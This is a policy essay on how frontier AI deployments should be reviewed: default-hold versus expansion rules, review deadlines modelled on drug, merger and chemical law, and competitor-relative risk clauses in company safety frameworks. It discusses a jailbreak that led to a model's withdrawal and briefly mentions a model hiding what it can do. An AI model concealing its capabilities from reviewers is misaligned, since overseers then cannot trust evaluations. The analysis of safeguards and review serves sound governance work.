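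A default-hold creates its own bad incentives. The developer has reason to choose tests that its model will pass, and a reviewer who fears blame can keep asking for more studies. A rule could combine the better incentives of both defaults by requiring the developer to supply a fixed set of evidence, including unfavourable results. If anything is missing, the deployment stays at its current stage. Once the set is complete, the reviewer must give reasons for stopping the expansion. This would work well for modest expansions, where an occasional wrong decision is tolerable.

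### Affirmative safety

The strongest case for a default-hold comes from advocates of "affirmative safety". In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that a regulator set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster and that developers show their risk is below it. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Developers could offer evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about their own security and emergency plans.

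Nuclear regulators set limits of this kind, such as an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Reactor engineers can calculate how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a comparable method for frontier models. *Taking control* (2023), which also supports affirmative safety, concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show" it. Until they do, a default-hold with a limit of 1 in 100,000 would in effect ban any model that might help make biological weapons.

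Some people would accept that ban. Under the simple rule, a limit of 1 in 100,000 is right when the harm would be 100,000 times as large as the benefit of expanding. That ratio is plausible for a pandemic but not for most cyber attacks, so the same limit should not apply to both. Wasil and colleagues give both the same illustrative limit, but they define the cyber risk as a major threat to national security, not an ordinary break-in.

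### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle has many versions. Under the weak one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That version does not mention a burden of proof. Strong versions, like Blackwelder's, prohibit an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

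Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids every choice. People think the principle gives guidance because they notice only some dangers. In particular, they tend to feel a loss more keenly than a benefit they never receive.

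Sunstein's objection applies to any argument for holding a model back that counts only what could go wrong after an expansion, but it does not defeat a default hold based on comparing the losses from holding wrongly and expanding wrongly. In the example, the loss from holding is at most 1, while the loss from a mistaken expansion could be 200, so a default that favours the smaller loss does give guidance. Sunstein also accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, and *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defends extra precautions against irreversible or catastrophic harms.

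Sunstein also suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a legal restriction. In decisions about expansion, one unexplained incident might lead to another week of tests, while a series of them would keep the deployment at its current stage.

### Permissionless innovation

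Adam Thierer, the R Street analyst who criticised the US government's informal approvals, is a leading advocate of "permissionless innovation". In a passage that Kaivanto quotes, he argues that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies unless there is a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and that society can deal with other problems as they arise. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer accepts precaution when harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". He also says that too much precaution has held back some industries, such as nuclear power.

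Thierer is right that nobody can foresee all the benefits of a general-purpose technology, so reviewers will tend to underestimate *B*. It also makes sense to fix problems later if they are small and the developer can reverse the expansion. But the requirement that harm be highly probable is hard to defend for a catastrophe. A 2% chance of losing 200 is not highly probable, but its expected loss is 4, four times the benefit in the example.

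A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 had a similar weakness. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of casualties or damage on the scale set in the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge would have decided. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

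### The cost of withholding defensive tools

Holding back a model can leave people exposed to attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious uses of AI. The simple rule can include this. Suppose that an expansion would help defenders so much that it lowered the chance of an equally costly attack from some other source by *q*. The developer should then expand if

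*p* − *q* < *B*/*L*.

If *q* is 0.3%, the limit on *p* rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. That is a large change, but a range of 0.1% to 2% is still inconclusive.

The defensive value of a wider release also depends on which defenders still lack access. If the largest software maintainers already have trusted access, opening the model to the public helps defence less than admitting those maintainers did, and it gives access to many more potential attackers. The defensive argument is therefore much stronger for expanding trusted access than for general availability. Sexton likewise wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first, within a system that would require a review before public release.

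Customers can also suffer when an existing deployment stops. Rasser reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, told a court that losing access in June was eroding its viability. A default-hold would not have caused that loss, because it keeps a deployment at its current level. A step-back takes away something people already rely on, which is a reason to settle doubts before expanding a deployment, if possible.

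### Defaults that depend on the step

The right default depends on the size of the expansion, because *B* and *L* change with it. Suppose a developer admits only 2,000 more vetted organisations, which brings a fifth of the benefit of a public release but only a fortieth of the possible harm. Then *B* is 0.2, *L* is 5, and the limit on *p* rises to 4%. The whole range from 0.1% to 2% is below that limit, so evidence that was inconclusive for the public release is good enough for the smaller expansion.

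Kaivanto makes a related case for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale. These limits keep possible losses small enough for a regulator to watch and learn before deciding. A restricted stage can do the same for a frontier model, unless one malicious user with access could cause the full loss of 200, in which case admitting fewer people lowers *p* but not *L*.

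The table sketches how the default could vary.

| Step | If the evidence is inconclusive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting more vetted organisations | Expand | Defenders benefit, and the developer can close accounts |
| Opening a hosted model with dangerous abilities to the public | Hold | Attackers can get in, and some harm will outlast a step-back |
| Loosening a safeguard against severe misuse | Hold | Existing users can do more, and outsiders may not notice |
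| Publishing the weights of such a model | Hold, with a stricter standard of proof | Nobody can recall the copies |

A developer might split a large expansion into many small ones to get the easier default, so the default should change to a hold once the total admitted since the last full review reaches a set number.

### Permissions that lapse

The evidence for an expansion becomes less reliable with time, as attackers find new jailbreaks and customers connect the model to tools that nobody tested it with. If a permission is permanent, somebody has to show that *p* has risen before the developer must scale back the deployment. A permission that lapses, for example after six months, repeats the default-hold at regular intervals, because to renew it the developer has to show that *p* is still low enough.

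Proposals differ on which decisions should expire. Rasser wants the burden of proof to rest with the government throughout, so its restrictions would end if it missed its deadlines. This would protect companies from officials who never lift them. Sexton wants time limits on decisions to release a model as well as on decisions to block one, which would also protect the public from risks that have grown since a release was approved.

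A serious problem with permissions that lapse is that renewal could easily become a formality. After six months, thousands of businesses may depend on the model, and a reviewer will be reluctant to cut them off. A lapse would be more credible if it returned the deployment to its previous stage, where vetted users keep their access, and if the developer had to tell customers the renewal date when they signed up. The developer should also have to submit new evidence each time, such as results from recent attacks on the safeguards, because resubmitting the original file would not show what had changed.

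A developer that files on time should not lose its permission because the reviewer is slow. The permission could continue until the reviewer answers, if the developer has reported no serious incident since the last renewal. If the developer files late or leaves out required evidence, the permission should end on its scheduled expiry date.

A permission to publish weights cannot usefully lapse, so the developer has to meet the full standard of proof beforehand.

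## What happens when a review deadline passes?

A reviewer can also be late with a first decision, when the developer has no earlier permission to fall back on. A review clock, or fixed period for the reviewer to act, is of little use unless everyone knows what happens when it runs out. Existing laws set four different outcomes.

### Four endings

Under deemed approval, an application succeeds if the reviewer does not decide in time. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, applies this rule to small changes to existing cell towers. Under the FCC's *Wireless Facility Modifications* (2021), a local government has 60 days to decide on a request. If it misses the deadline, the request counts as granted once the applicant notifies the government in writing that the time has run out.

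Automatic approval does little harm to local governments, because they have to approve a request to modify a tower anyway if the change does not substantially alter its dimensions. If a request that should have been denied is approved, the usual result is an oversized mast, and the town can go to court.

Other laws let the applicant proceed without treating silence as approval. Companies planning a large merger must notify two US antitrust agencies under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act and wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may complete the deal, but under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, either agency can still challenge it later. Late challenges are hard to win. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 to undo the deal, and lost at trial in 2025.

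US drug trials work in a similar way. According to the eCFR, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". The FDA can also order a hold later, by telephone if necessary, for example if patients face an unreasonable risk of injury. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explains that these procedures suit reviewers who have little time to decide.

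A missed deadline can also have no legal effect. Once a company has fully answered the concerns behind a clinical hold, the FDA must reply within 30 days, but the trial may not resume until it does, even if the reply is late. Similarly, if the FDA misses its target date for deciding on a new drug, the company still can't sell the drug.

The fourth ending is deemed refusal. In England, a local authority normally has eight weeks to decide on a minor planning application. If it misses that deadline, the applicant can appeal to the national government as if the authority had refused. The applicant still cannot build, but can use the appeal to get a different decision-maker. The AI Kill Switch Act would treat silence the same way when a developer asks for an order to be reconsidered.

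| Clock | Time | If the reviewer is silent | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to cell towers | 60 days | The request is granted once the applicant gives notice | The town can sue |
| Large mergers | 30 days | The companies may merge | The agencies can still challenge the deal |
| New drug trials | 30 days | The trial may start | The FDA can order a hold at any time |
| Request to lift a clinical hold | 30 days | The trial stays stopped | The company waits |
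| Minor planning applications in England | 8 weeks | The applicant may treat it as a refusal | An appeal to the national government |

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)*, a drug trial on volunteers may begin if the FDA has not responded within 30 days. The agency has the same 30 days to review emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, but that research may not begin without its written authorisation. Like most potential victims of AI misuse, these patients never agreed to the risk.

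### The drug law of 1962

From 1938 to 1962, new medicines reached the US market through a form of deemed approval. Congress created this system in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The law required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. An application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the FDA refused it or postponed the date, which it could do until no later than 180 days after filing.

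In September 1960, Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and told Merrell that its application was incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted it, a new 60-day review period began. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961, and Merrell gave up its application the following March.

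Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly restarting the review period. A less determined reviewer could have let it through by letting the deadline pass. Even so, Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research, which did not need the FDA's clearance at the time.

In October 1962 Congress changed the law so that a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had missed its review deadline. The FDA now had 180 days to approve a drug or offer the company a hearing. Manufacturers also had to prove that their drugs worked.

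By one common estimate, the average time to approve a new drug rose from 7 months in 1962 to 30 months in 1967. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year before the 1962 amendments to about 16 a year after them, and he blamed the amendments for most of the drop. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless. The FDA's own findings supported the second point. When it re-examined more than 3,400 products from the earlier period, it found over 1,000 of them ineffective.

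Congress raised the standard of proof in the same law, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the new default. But the FDA later became faster without returning to automatic approval. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund reviewers. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

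### The chemicals law of 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the period to 180 days. If the EPA took no action before the period ended, the company could start production.

Companies did not have to test a new chemical before notifying the EPA, and the GAO reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. By then the EPA had reviewed about 32,000 new chemicals and had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500. Some of the rest were surely harmless, but the EPA often had to judge a chemical by its resemblance to others, and if it could not resolve a case by the deadline, the chemical went ahead.

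In June 2016 Congress ended this default. The EPA must now decide whether each new chemical presents an unreasonable risk, may present one, or is not likely to. It must also restrict a chemical if it has too little information to judge. If the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but it still has to decide, and the company must wait until it does.

The number of cases under review roughly doubled, to about 600, by early 2017, partly because the law applied immediately to chemicals already under review. In August 2017 the EPA announced that it had cleared the backlog, but the GAO later found that the agency had finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days from 2017 to 2022. The GAO attributed the missed deadlines partly to poor workforce planning. The EPA can also ask a company to suspend the review period, and a company that needs a favourable decision has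 little reason to refuse.

The EPA restricted new chemicals far more often than before, though how often depended partly on who ran the agency. From about 2018 until March 2021, it cleared many chemicals by judging mainly the company's intended uses, and dealt with other uses in separate rules.

Under the old law, chemicals could reach the market without a proper assessment. The new law made companies wait for the EPA, which didn't have enough staff, and the refund was apparently too weak a penalty to make the agency meet its deadlines. A legislature that requires a finding for AI models should therefore fund the reviewer at the same time.

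### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In return for fees from drug companies, the FDA agreed to target dates for its decisions, typically six months for priority drugs and ten or twelve months for others. A drug does not automatically go on sale if the FDA misses a date, but the agency has a reason to meet its dates because Congress has to renew the fees every five years.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined how review deadlines affected FDA decisions, using data on all drugs with new active ingredients that the agency approved between 1950 and 2005. After the deadlines were introduced, approvals bunched in the weeks before them. For drugs submitted since January 1993, the study compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time.

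| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 1% of other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean a withdrawal rate of about 5% for drugs approved just before a deadline. Because withdrawals are rare, this estimate is imprecise, and the rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 22%.

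In a letter to the same journal, FDA staff reported errors in the study's data and said they found no significant link after correcting them. The researchers corrected their data and maintained that the pattern held. Carpenter and other colleagues reached a similar result in 2012 with more measures of safety. Downing and colleagues (2017), a separate group, studied 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They found that safety problems were about 1.9 times as frequent among those approved close to a deadline.

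The link is therefore fairly credible, but its cause is less certain. Reviewers may rush to meet a deadline. They may also settle the easy cases early and leave the doubtful ones until last, which would make the drugs approved near a deadline riskier even if nobody rushed. The 2012 study gives some support to the first explanation, because its evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short discussion late in the review.

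Under either explanation, an approval on the last day deserves closer monitoring. The FDA could also have met its target by telling a company that its application was not yet good enough, so letting reviewers say "not yet" may not remove the pressure to approve.

### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

Officials had argued about the length of the executive order's access period, which comes before a covered model's first release to trusted partners. An earlier draft, which President Trump declined to sign in May, allowed up to 90 days, according to CIO Dive. The industry reportedly wanted 14, according to SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period*. In the same article, Klaas Meinke of the security company Hadrian says 30 days is enough because the risks fall into known categories. His claim is plausible for a standard set of tests but less so for a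 new kind of failure, such as a model that hides what it can do.

How a review ends matters at least as much as its length, since a 14-day review that officials can extend indefinitely may last longer than a firm 90-day one. The order, as published in the Federal Register, describes only a period of access and doesn't require officials to reach a conclusion or tell the developer what they found. The 30 days count back from the developer's planned release date, so it is unclear what happens if that date moves. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to demand an answer.

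A developer that hears nothing by the deadline can apparently go ahead legally, because taking part was voluntary. Just Security points out that a binding permit process would need a basis in statute, which the order does not invoke. The government could still act afterwards under other laws. The 30 days are therefore most like the waiting period for mergers. One large difference is that an antitrust agency must go to court to stop a merger after the waiting period ends, whereas the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market with a letter.

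The framework may fill some of these gaps, since it was expected to set rules for the government's access, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

### De Mooy's proposal

De Mooy argues that the release of GPT-5.6 showed that nobody had defined when the review started, what justified extending it or what happened when time ran out. She proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model by default. To delay the release further, the government would have to cite a legal power and give its reasons.

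Each review would end in one of five ways:

- the developer may proceed;
- it may proceed with conditions;
- it may deploy the model only to a limited extent;
- it must wait for a limited time while officials gather more evidence;
- the government restricts the model under a named legal power.

De Mooy proposes that officials explain each decision in writing, citing published standards, and that the developer be able to appeal to another authority. De Mooy also wants annual public figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If the reviewing body failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress.

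The proposal would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely by not responding, and would give developers and customers a date to plan around. It also suits a voluntary process, because if developers still had to wait after the review period expired, the review would amount to the licence that the order disclaims.

Release by default is harder to defend for a model with dangerous abilities, because the reviewers may simply have been too busy to respond. Neither release by default nor a required finding makes up for a shortage of reviewers. Suppose a testing centre can review five models a month and developers submit six. With release by default, one model a month is released unreviewed, or reviewers spend a sixth less time on each. If release requires a finding, 12 models are waiting after a year, and a new one waits almost two and a half months for its review to start.

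A developer could also exploit the deadline by submitting a poorly documented model, or several models at once, and waiting for it to pass. The reviewer may still have real doubts on the last day. The fourth outcome, a limited delay, gives the reviewer more time, but if it can be repeated without a cap, it could become the indefinite hold that the proposal is meant to prevent. If repeats are capped, the reviewer may still have doubts when the last delay ends.

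The safety of release by default also depends on what powers remain to restrict a model afterwards. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. The version in the FRONTIER Act covers only imminent catastrophic risks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, so it would not help a reviewer who merely could not tell whether a model was safe.

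De Mooy's default, which lets the developer proceed if the reviewer hasn't responded by the deadline, is right for the order's actual deadline because it comes before a small and largely reversible step. For the public release of a dangerous model, it makes more sense to hold the release until the reviewer approves it, and that rule would have to be written into a statute.

### What a usable clock needs

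**The reviewer cannot postpone the start of the review period.** The FCC's *Accelerating Wireless and Wireline Broadband Deployment by Removing Barriers to Infrastructure Investment* (2020) describes local governments that treated a request as incomplete until the applicant had met officials, consulted neighbourhood councils or spoken at public hearings. The FCC ruled that the 60-day review period begins once the applicant has taken the first step in the local procedure and sent documents showing that the request qualifies. That step must be within the applicant's control and easy to verify, so asking for a meeting is enough, even if the town never holds it.

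For an AI model, the review period could start once the developer has provided working access to the version it plans to release and submitted every item on a published list of evidence. An automatic receipt would fix the date. At Vermont Yankee, by contrast, an official could have delayed the start of the 96-hour wait by being slow to confirm receipt. One agency should also be in charge. According to the FTC, both antitrust agencies receive notice of a merger, but only one reviews it.

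A local government can pause the review clock on a cell tower application if it lists the missing documents in writing within 30 days. After the applicant replies, the government has 10 days to say that something on the list is still missing, and it cannot add new items. A general freeze on applications does not pause the clock.

These rules would have been dangerous in 1960, because Kelsey could not have kept sending Merrell's application back for new reasons. Under deemed approval, every limit on pausing makes it more likely that something unsafe gets through. Strict limits are much safer when a missed deadline does not count as approval. Even then, someone reviewing an AI model should be able to ask new questions about new facts, such as a jailbreak discovered during the review. The clock can keep running if the developer adds a filter, but it should start again if the developer substitutes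 a more capable model.

An antitrust agency that needs more information can extend the merger waiting period by up to 30 days after the companies supply it. Any further extension requires a court order or, in practice, the companies' agreement. A company that thinks the request is unreasonably burdensome can appeal to a senior official who is not responsible for the case. An AI reviewer could have one similar extension if it named the test it still had to run and the result that would settle the matter. The reviewer should publish any further extension that the developer accepts, because the EPA's experience suggests that companies do not always agree freely.

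**An ending for each kind of step.** The table sketches a clock for a hosted model. The numbers are illustrations.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer provides the model and the listed evidence, and an automatic receipt starts the clock |
| 5 | Last day for the reviewer to list missing items, which pauses the clock |
| 20 | The reviewer sends the developer its main doubts in writing |
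| 30 | The reviewer gives a decision with reasons, or uses its one extension |
| 60 | Last day for a decision after an extension |
| Deadline passes in silence, for more vetted users | The developer may expand after giving written notice, and the reviewer may still order a halt |
| Deadline passes in silence, for the public | The model stays at its stage, and a second official has 10 days to decide |

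The day-20 letter is meant to bring out doubts before the last-minute rush. The reviewer should also be able to finish early, as the FDA and the antitrust agencies can, so that an easy case doesn't take the full 30 days.

If the second official also fails to respond, the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision within days. The court would only have to judge whether the government had answered, not whether the model was safe. The reviewer should also have to report every missed deadline to Congress, along with how many staff it had and how many models were waiting, so that legislators can tell whether the agency is stalling or they have given it too few staff.

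## Should a rival's release count as a reason to expand?

If a rival releases a model with similar abilities halfway through a 30-day review, the developer under review will probably argue that the release changes the decision. The developer can argue this on two grounds.

The marginal-risk argument is that the release adds little to the harm people can already do with other tools. The parity argument is that a developer that holds back alone loses revenue and influence without making anyone safer, because customers and attackers will use the rival's model.

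A developer whose model is much better at cyber attacks than anything else on the market cannot honestly make the marginal-risk argument, but it still loses customers by waiting. The parity argument also assumes that holding back makes nobody safer, which is itself a claim about marginal risk. If that claim is false, the only reason left to expand is to avoid the developer's own losses.

A second release can add a good deal of risk even if the rival's model, already on the market, is equally capable. Suppose two hosted models could each carry out the same attack, and each has a 10% chance this month of a jailbreak that unlocks it. With only one model on the market, attackers have a 10% chance of getting the ability. Releasing the second raises that to 19% if the safeguards fail independently. If the rival's model has no safeguards, attackers already have the ability, and the second release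 adds almost no risk.

### Measuring what a release adds

The usual method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who asked in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) how much risk downloadable models add to that from closed models and older tools such as web search. They adapted their six steps from computer security:

1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how.
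2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Gather evidence of how much risk the model adds.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found the research was not yet good enough to say how much risk open models added. The studies had covered different steps, which partly explained why their conclusions conflicted.

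Kapoor and colleagues compared a kind of release with the tools that came before it. AI companies now use the same idea to compare themselves with each other, so they have an interest in the result.

### What the companies' rules allow

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI analysis, finds that six companies indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider risk relative to rivals' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. If a rival released a similar model with weaker safeguards, one of these companies might weaken its own safeguards.

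OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. OpenAI writes that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. It may do so only in the same area of capability, so a rival's careless release of a hacking tool would not justify a weaker biology filter. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

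| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival's system reaches "High" or "Critical" without comparable safeguards | Marginal risk plays "a major role" in the case for a release |
| Evidence | Rigorous confirmation, and an assessment that overall risk does not rise meaningfully | An argument in the Risk Report |
| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with approval from the board and trust |
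| Disclosure | Public acknowledgement, and information showing that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's | The published Risk Report, with redactions |

OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. Its Safety Advisory Group routinely considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the conditions in the table do not apply to that judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it might not mention that a rival's model had made the group slightly more lenient.

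Anthropic said in its October 2024 policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. According to *Time*, in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, Anthropic promised to match or surpass rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company in a close race will seldom be sure that it leads, so the promise to delay may rarely apply. Version 3.4 still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

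The thresholds in Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) depend partly on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a plain reading, a model does not meet that condition if a rival's model could enable the same catastrophe, so Meta could take the rival's model into account without a separate clause or a public announcement.

Google DeepMind (2025) calls security a collective-action problem, because one developer's measures are worth much less if others do not adopt them. This is true of protecting model weights from theft, since a thief can steal from the least secure company. But it is a better reason for a developer to press rivals to raise their standards than to lower its own.

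Anthropic came close to using such a clause in February, when it dropped its promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee giving personal views, notes that earlier versions always warned that key commitments might change if other developers did not make similar ones. But Anthropic rewrote its policy for all future models instead of lowering the safeguards on a particular one, so it never had to show that a rival's model already posed the same danger.

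OpenAI's clause may change when the company finishes rewriting its framework. In November, the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the "High" and "Critical" thresholds that the clause depends on.

### Anthropic's comparison with other models

Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument in June, after the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the software flaws in the demonstration Anthropic had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

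Anthropic later named some of those models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic tested eight other models on the one flaw that Fable had also shown how to exploit, and all eight could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

These results are good evidence that Fable's answers in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. They are weaker evidence that the jailbreak was harmless, because an easy flaw cannot distinguish a strong model from a weak one. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described the model as more capable than any it had made generally available, with a lead that grew as tasks became longer and more complex, so the same technique might have revealed more on a harder program. Anthropic maintained that the technique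 exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. But it did not report that the government's testers, who had examined Fable's safeguards, had also checked the comparison with other models.

An independent tester could check the claim by hiding flaws of varying difficulty in software that none of the models had seen. The tester would give the jailbroken Fable and the alternatives the same tools, number of attempts and budget. If Fable found 45 of 100 flaws and the best alternative found only 20, the jailbreak would add a lot, even if both models had found every flaw in Amazon's report.

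If the best alternative found 43, the jailbreak would appear to add little, but 100 flaws would be too few to be sure. If the two results are independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so Fable's true lead could be as large as 16. Reducing the margin to five points would take roughly 750 flaws. The tester should also measure the time and skill an attack requires, since a jailbreak that lets a beginner do in a day what took an expert a month adds risk even if the finished attack is the same.

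Anthropic's June statement also claimed, much more broadly, that its safeguards and monitoring made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". Matching a few answers cannot establish that. Anthropic would have to compare how often attackers get past each company's safeguards, how much they can do before someone stops them, and how much harm results. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that companies may lack the information to verify that a rival's safeguards are weaker.

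### Downloadable models as a baseline

Kimi K2.7's result matters more to the marginal-risk argument than GPT-5.5's does, because Kimi's weights are public and nobody can recall them. Outsiders can also test a downloadable model thoroughly, including with its safeguards removed, so they don't have to guess what attackers can get from it.

Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights 12 days later. To limit misuse, the company removed material about cyber attacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the downloadable models on an index from Artificial Analysis, as Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight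 Models?*

The best score on that test by a model that any attacker can download rose by 48 percentage points, even though Moonshot had tried to reduce its model's ability. A developer whose hosted model scored 85% could now say that it added only four points to what attackers could already download, whereas a month earlier the same model would have added about 52.

The four-point difference could still matter, because the tasks Kimi fails are probably among the hardest and may include attacks on well-defended systems. A developer should therefore show which tasks its model can do that Kimi cannot, as well as the difference in scores.

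If a hosted model is no better than a downloadable one, opening it to the public could slightly reduce risk. Some attackers would use the hosted model because it is more convenient, and its developer could catch them.

A rival's expected release is a much weaker reason to expand than a model attackers can already use. If a comparable downloadable model is six months away, releasing now because "someone will do it anyway" would give up six months of the head start that OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls a "defender's window".

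### The moving baseline

Each release changes the baseline against which the next developer measures added risk. Suppose a release is acceptable if it adds no more than 5% to the risk already present. After ten releases that each add the full 5%, the risk is 1.05<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.63 times its original level, even though every developer has followed the rule. After 20 such releases, which a few companies could make in a year, it is about 2.65 times its original level.

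Real releases won't all add 5%, and some of the new risk will disappear as defenders repair software. The example shows only that small increases can add up to a large one without any developer breaking the rule. OpenAI's clause has this weakness because the test is whether each adjustment would "meaningfully" increase overall risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively. GovAI similarly feared that other companies would use Anthropic's February revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

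The jailbreak scale that Anthropic proposed after the Fable dispute also has a moving baseline, because it compares a jailbreak with existing tools. The same jailbreak of the same model would score lower after a rival's release, even though nobody would be safer. The score is a reasonable way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but governments should not use it alone to judge whether a deployment's risk is acceptable.

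One remedy is to compare every model with the tools available on a fixed date. OpenAI does this in part of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A model reaches the second of three risk tiers for chemical and biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release in 2026 cannot change that result. The baseline for the framework's lowest tiers can move, because it is "publicly available" information or resources.

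A fixed baseline stops the compounding, but the increases still add up. Ten releases that each add 5% of the original risk raise the total by 50%. The baseline also becomes less useful for individual decisions as it ages. If attackers can already download a model that far exceeds the tools available in 2021, a strict filter on an equivalent hosted model may burden honest users and prevent very little harm.

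A cap on total risk would deal with the accumulation. With a cap at 20% above the original level, four releases that each add 5% would use up the whole allowance. Someone would then have to decide which developers could use it, and one careless release could leave none for anyone else. The larger problem is that nobody can measure total risk well enough to know when it has risen by 20%.

Another possible rule is that a rival's release could justify expanding to the public only if the developer's model, with its safeguards, were no more dangerous than the rival's model, which attackers can already use. OpenAI's clause is slightly stricter, because it requires OpenAI's safeguards to remain more protective than the rival's.

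A weakness of matching is that the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. Errors in judging a rival's model could also bring back the moving baseline. If each developer overestimates the danger of its rival's model by 5% and then matches its own estimate, the tenth model is again 63% more dangerous than the one they started from. This is a good reason to have someone other than the developer make the comparison.

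Matching still seems the most practical of these rules for a single expansion, because it doesn't require estimating the world's total risk. The developer should compare its model with what attackers can get now, and also publish a comparison with what they could get on a fixed date. The second comparison would let others see how far a series of individually reasonable decisions had moved the standard.

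### The cost of holding back alone

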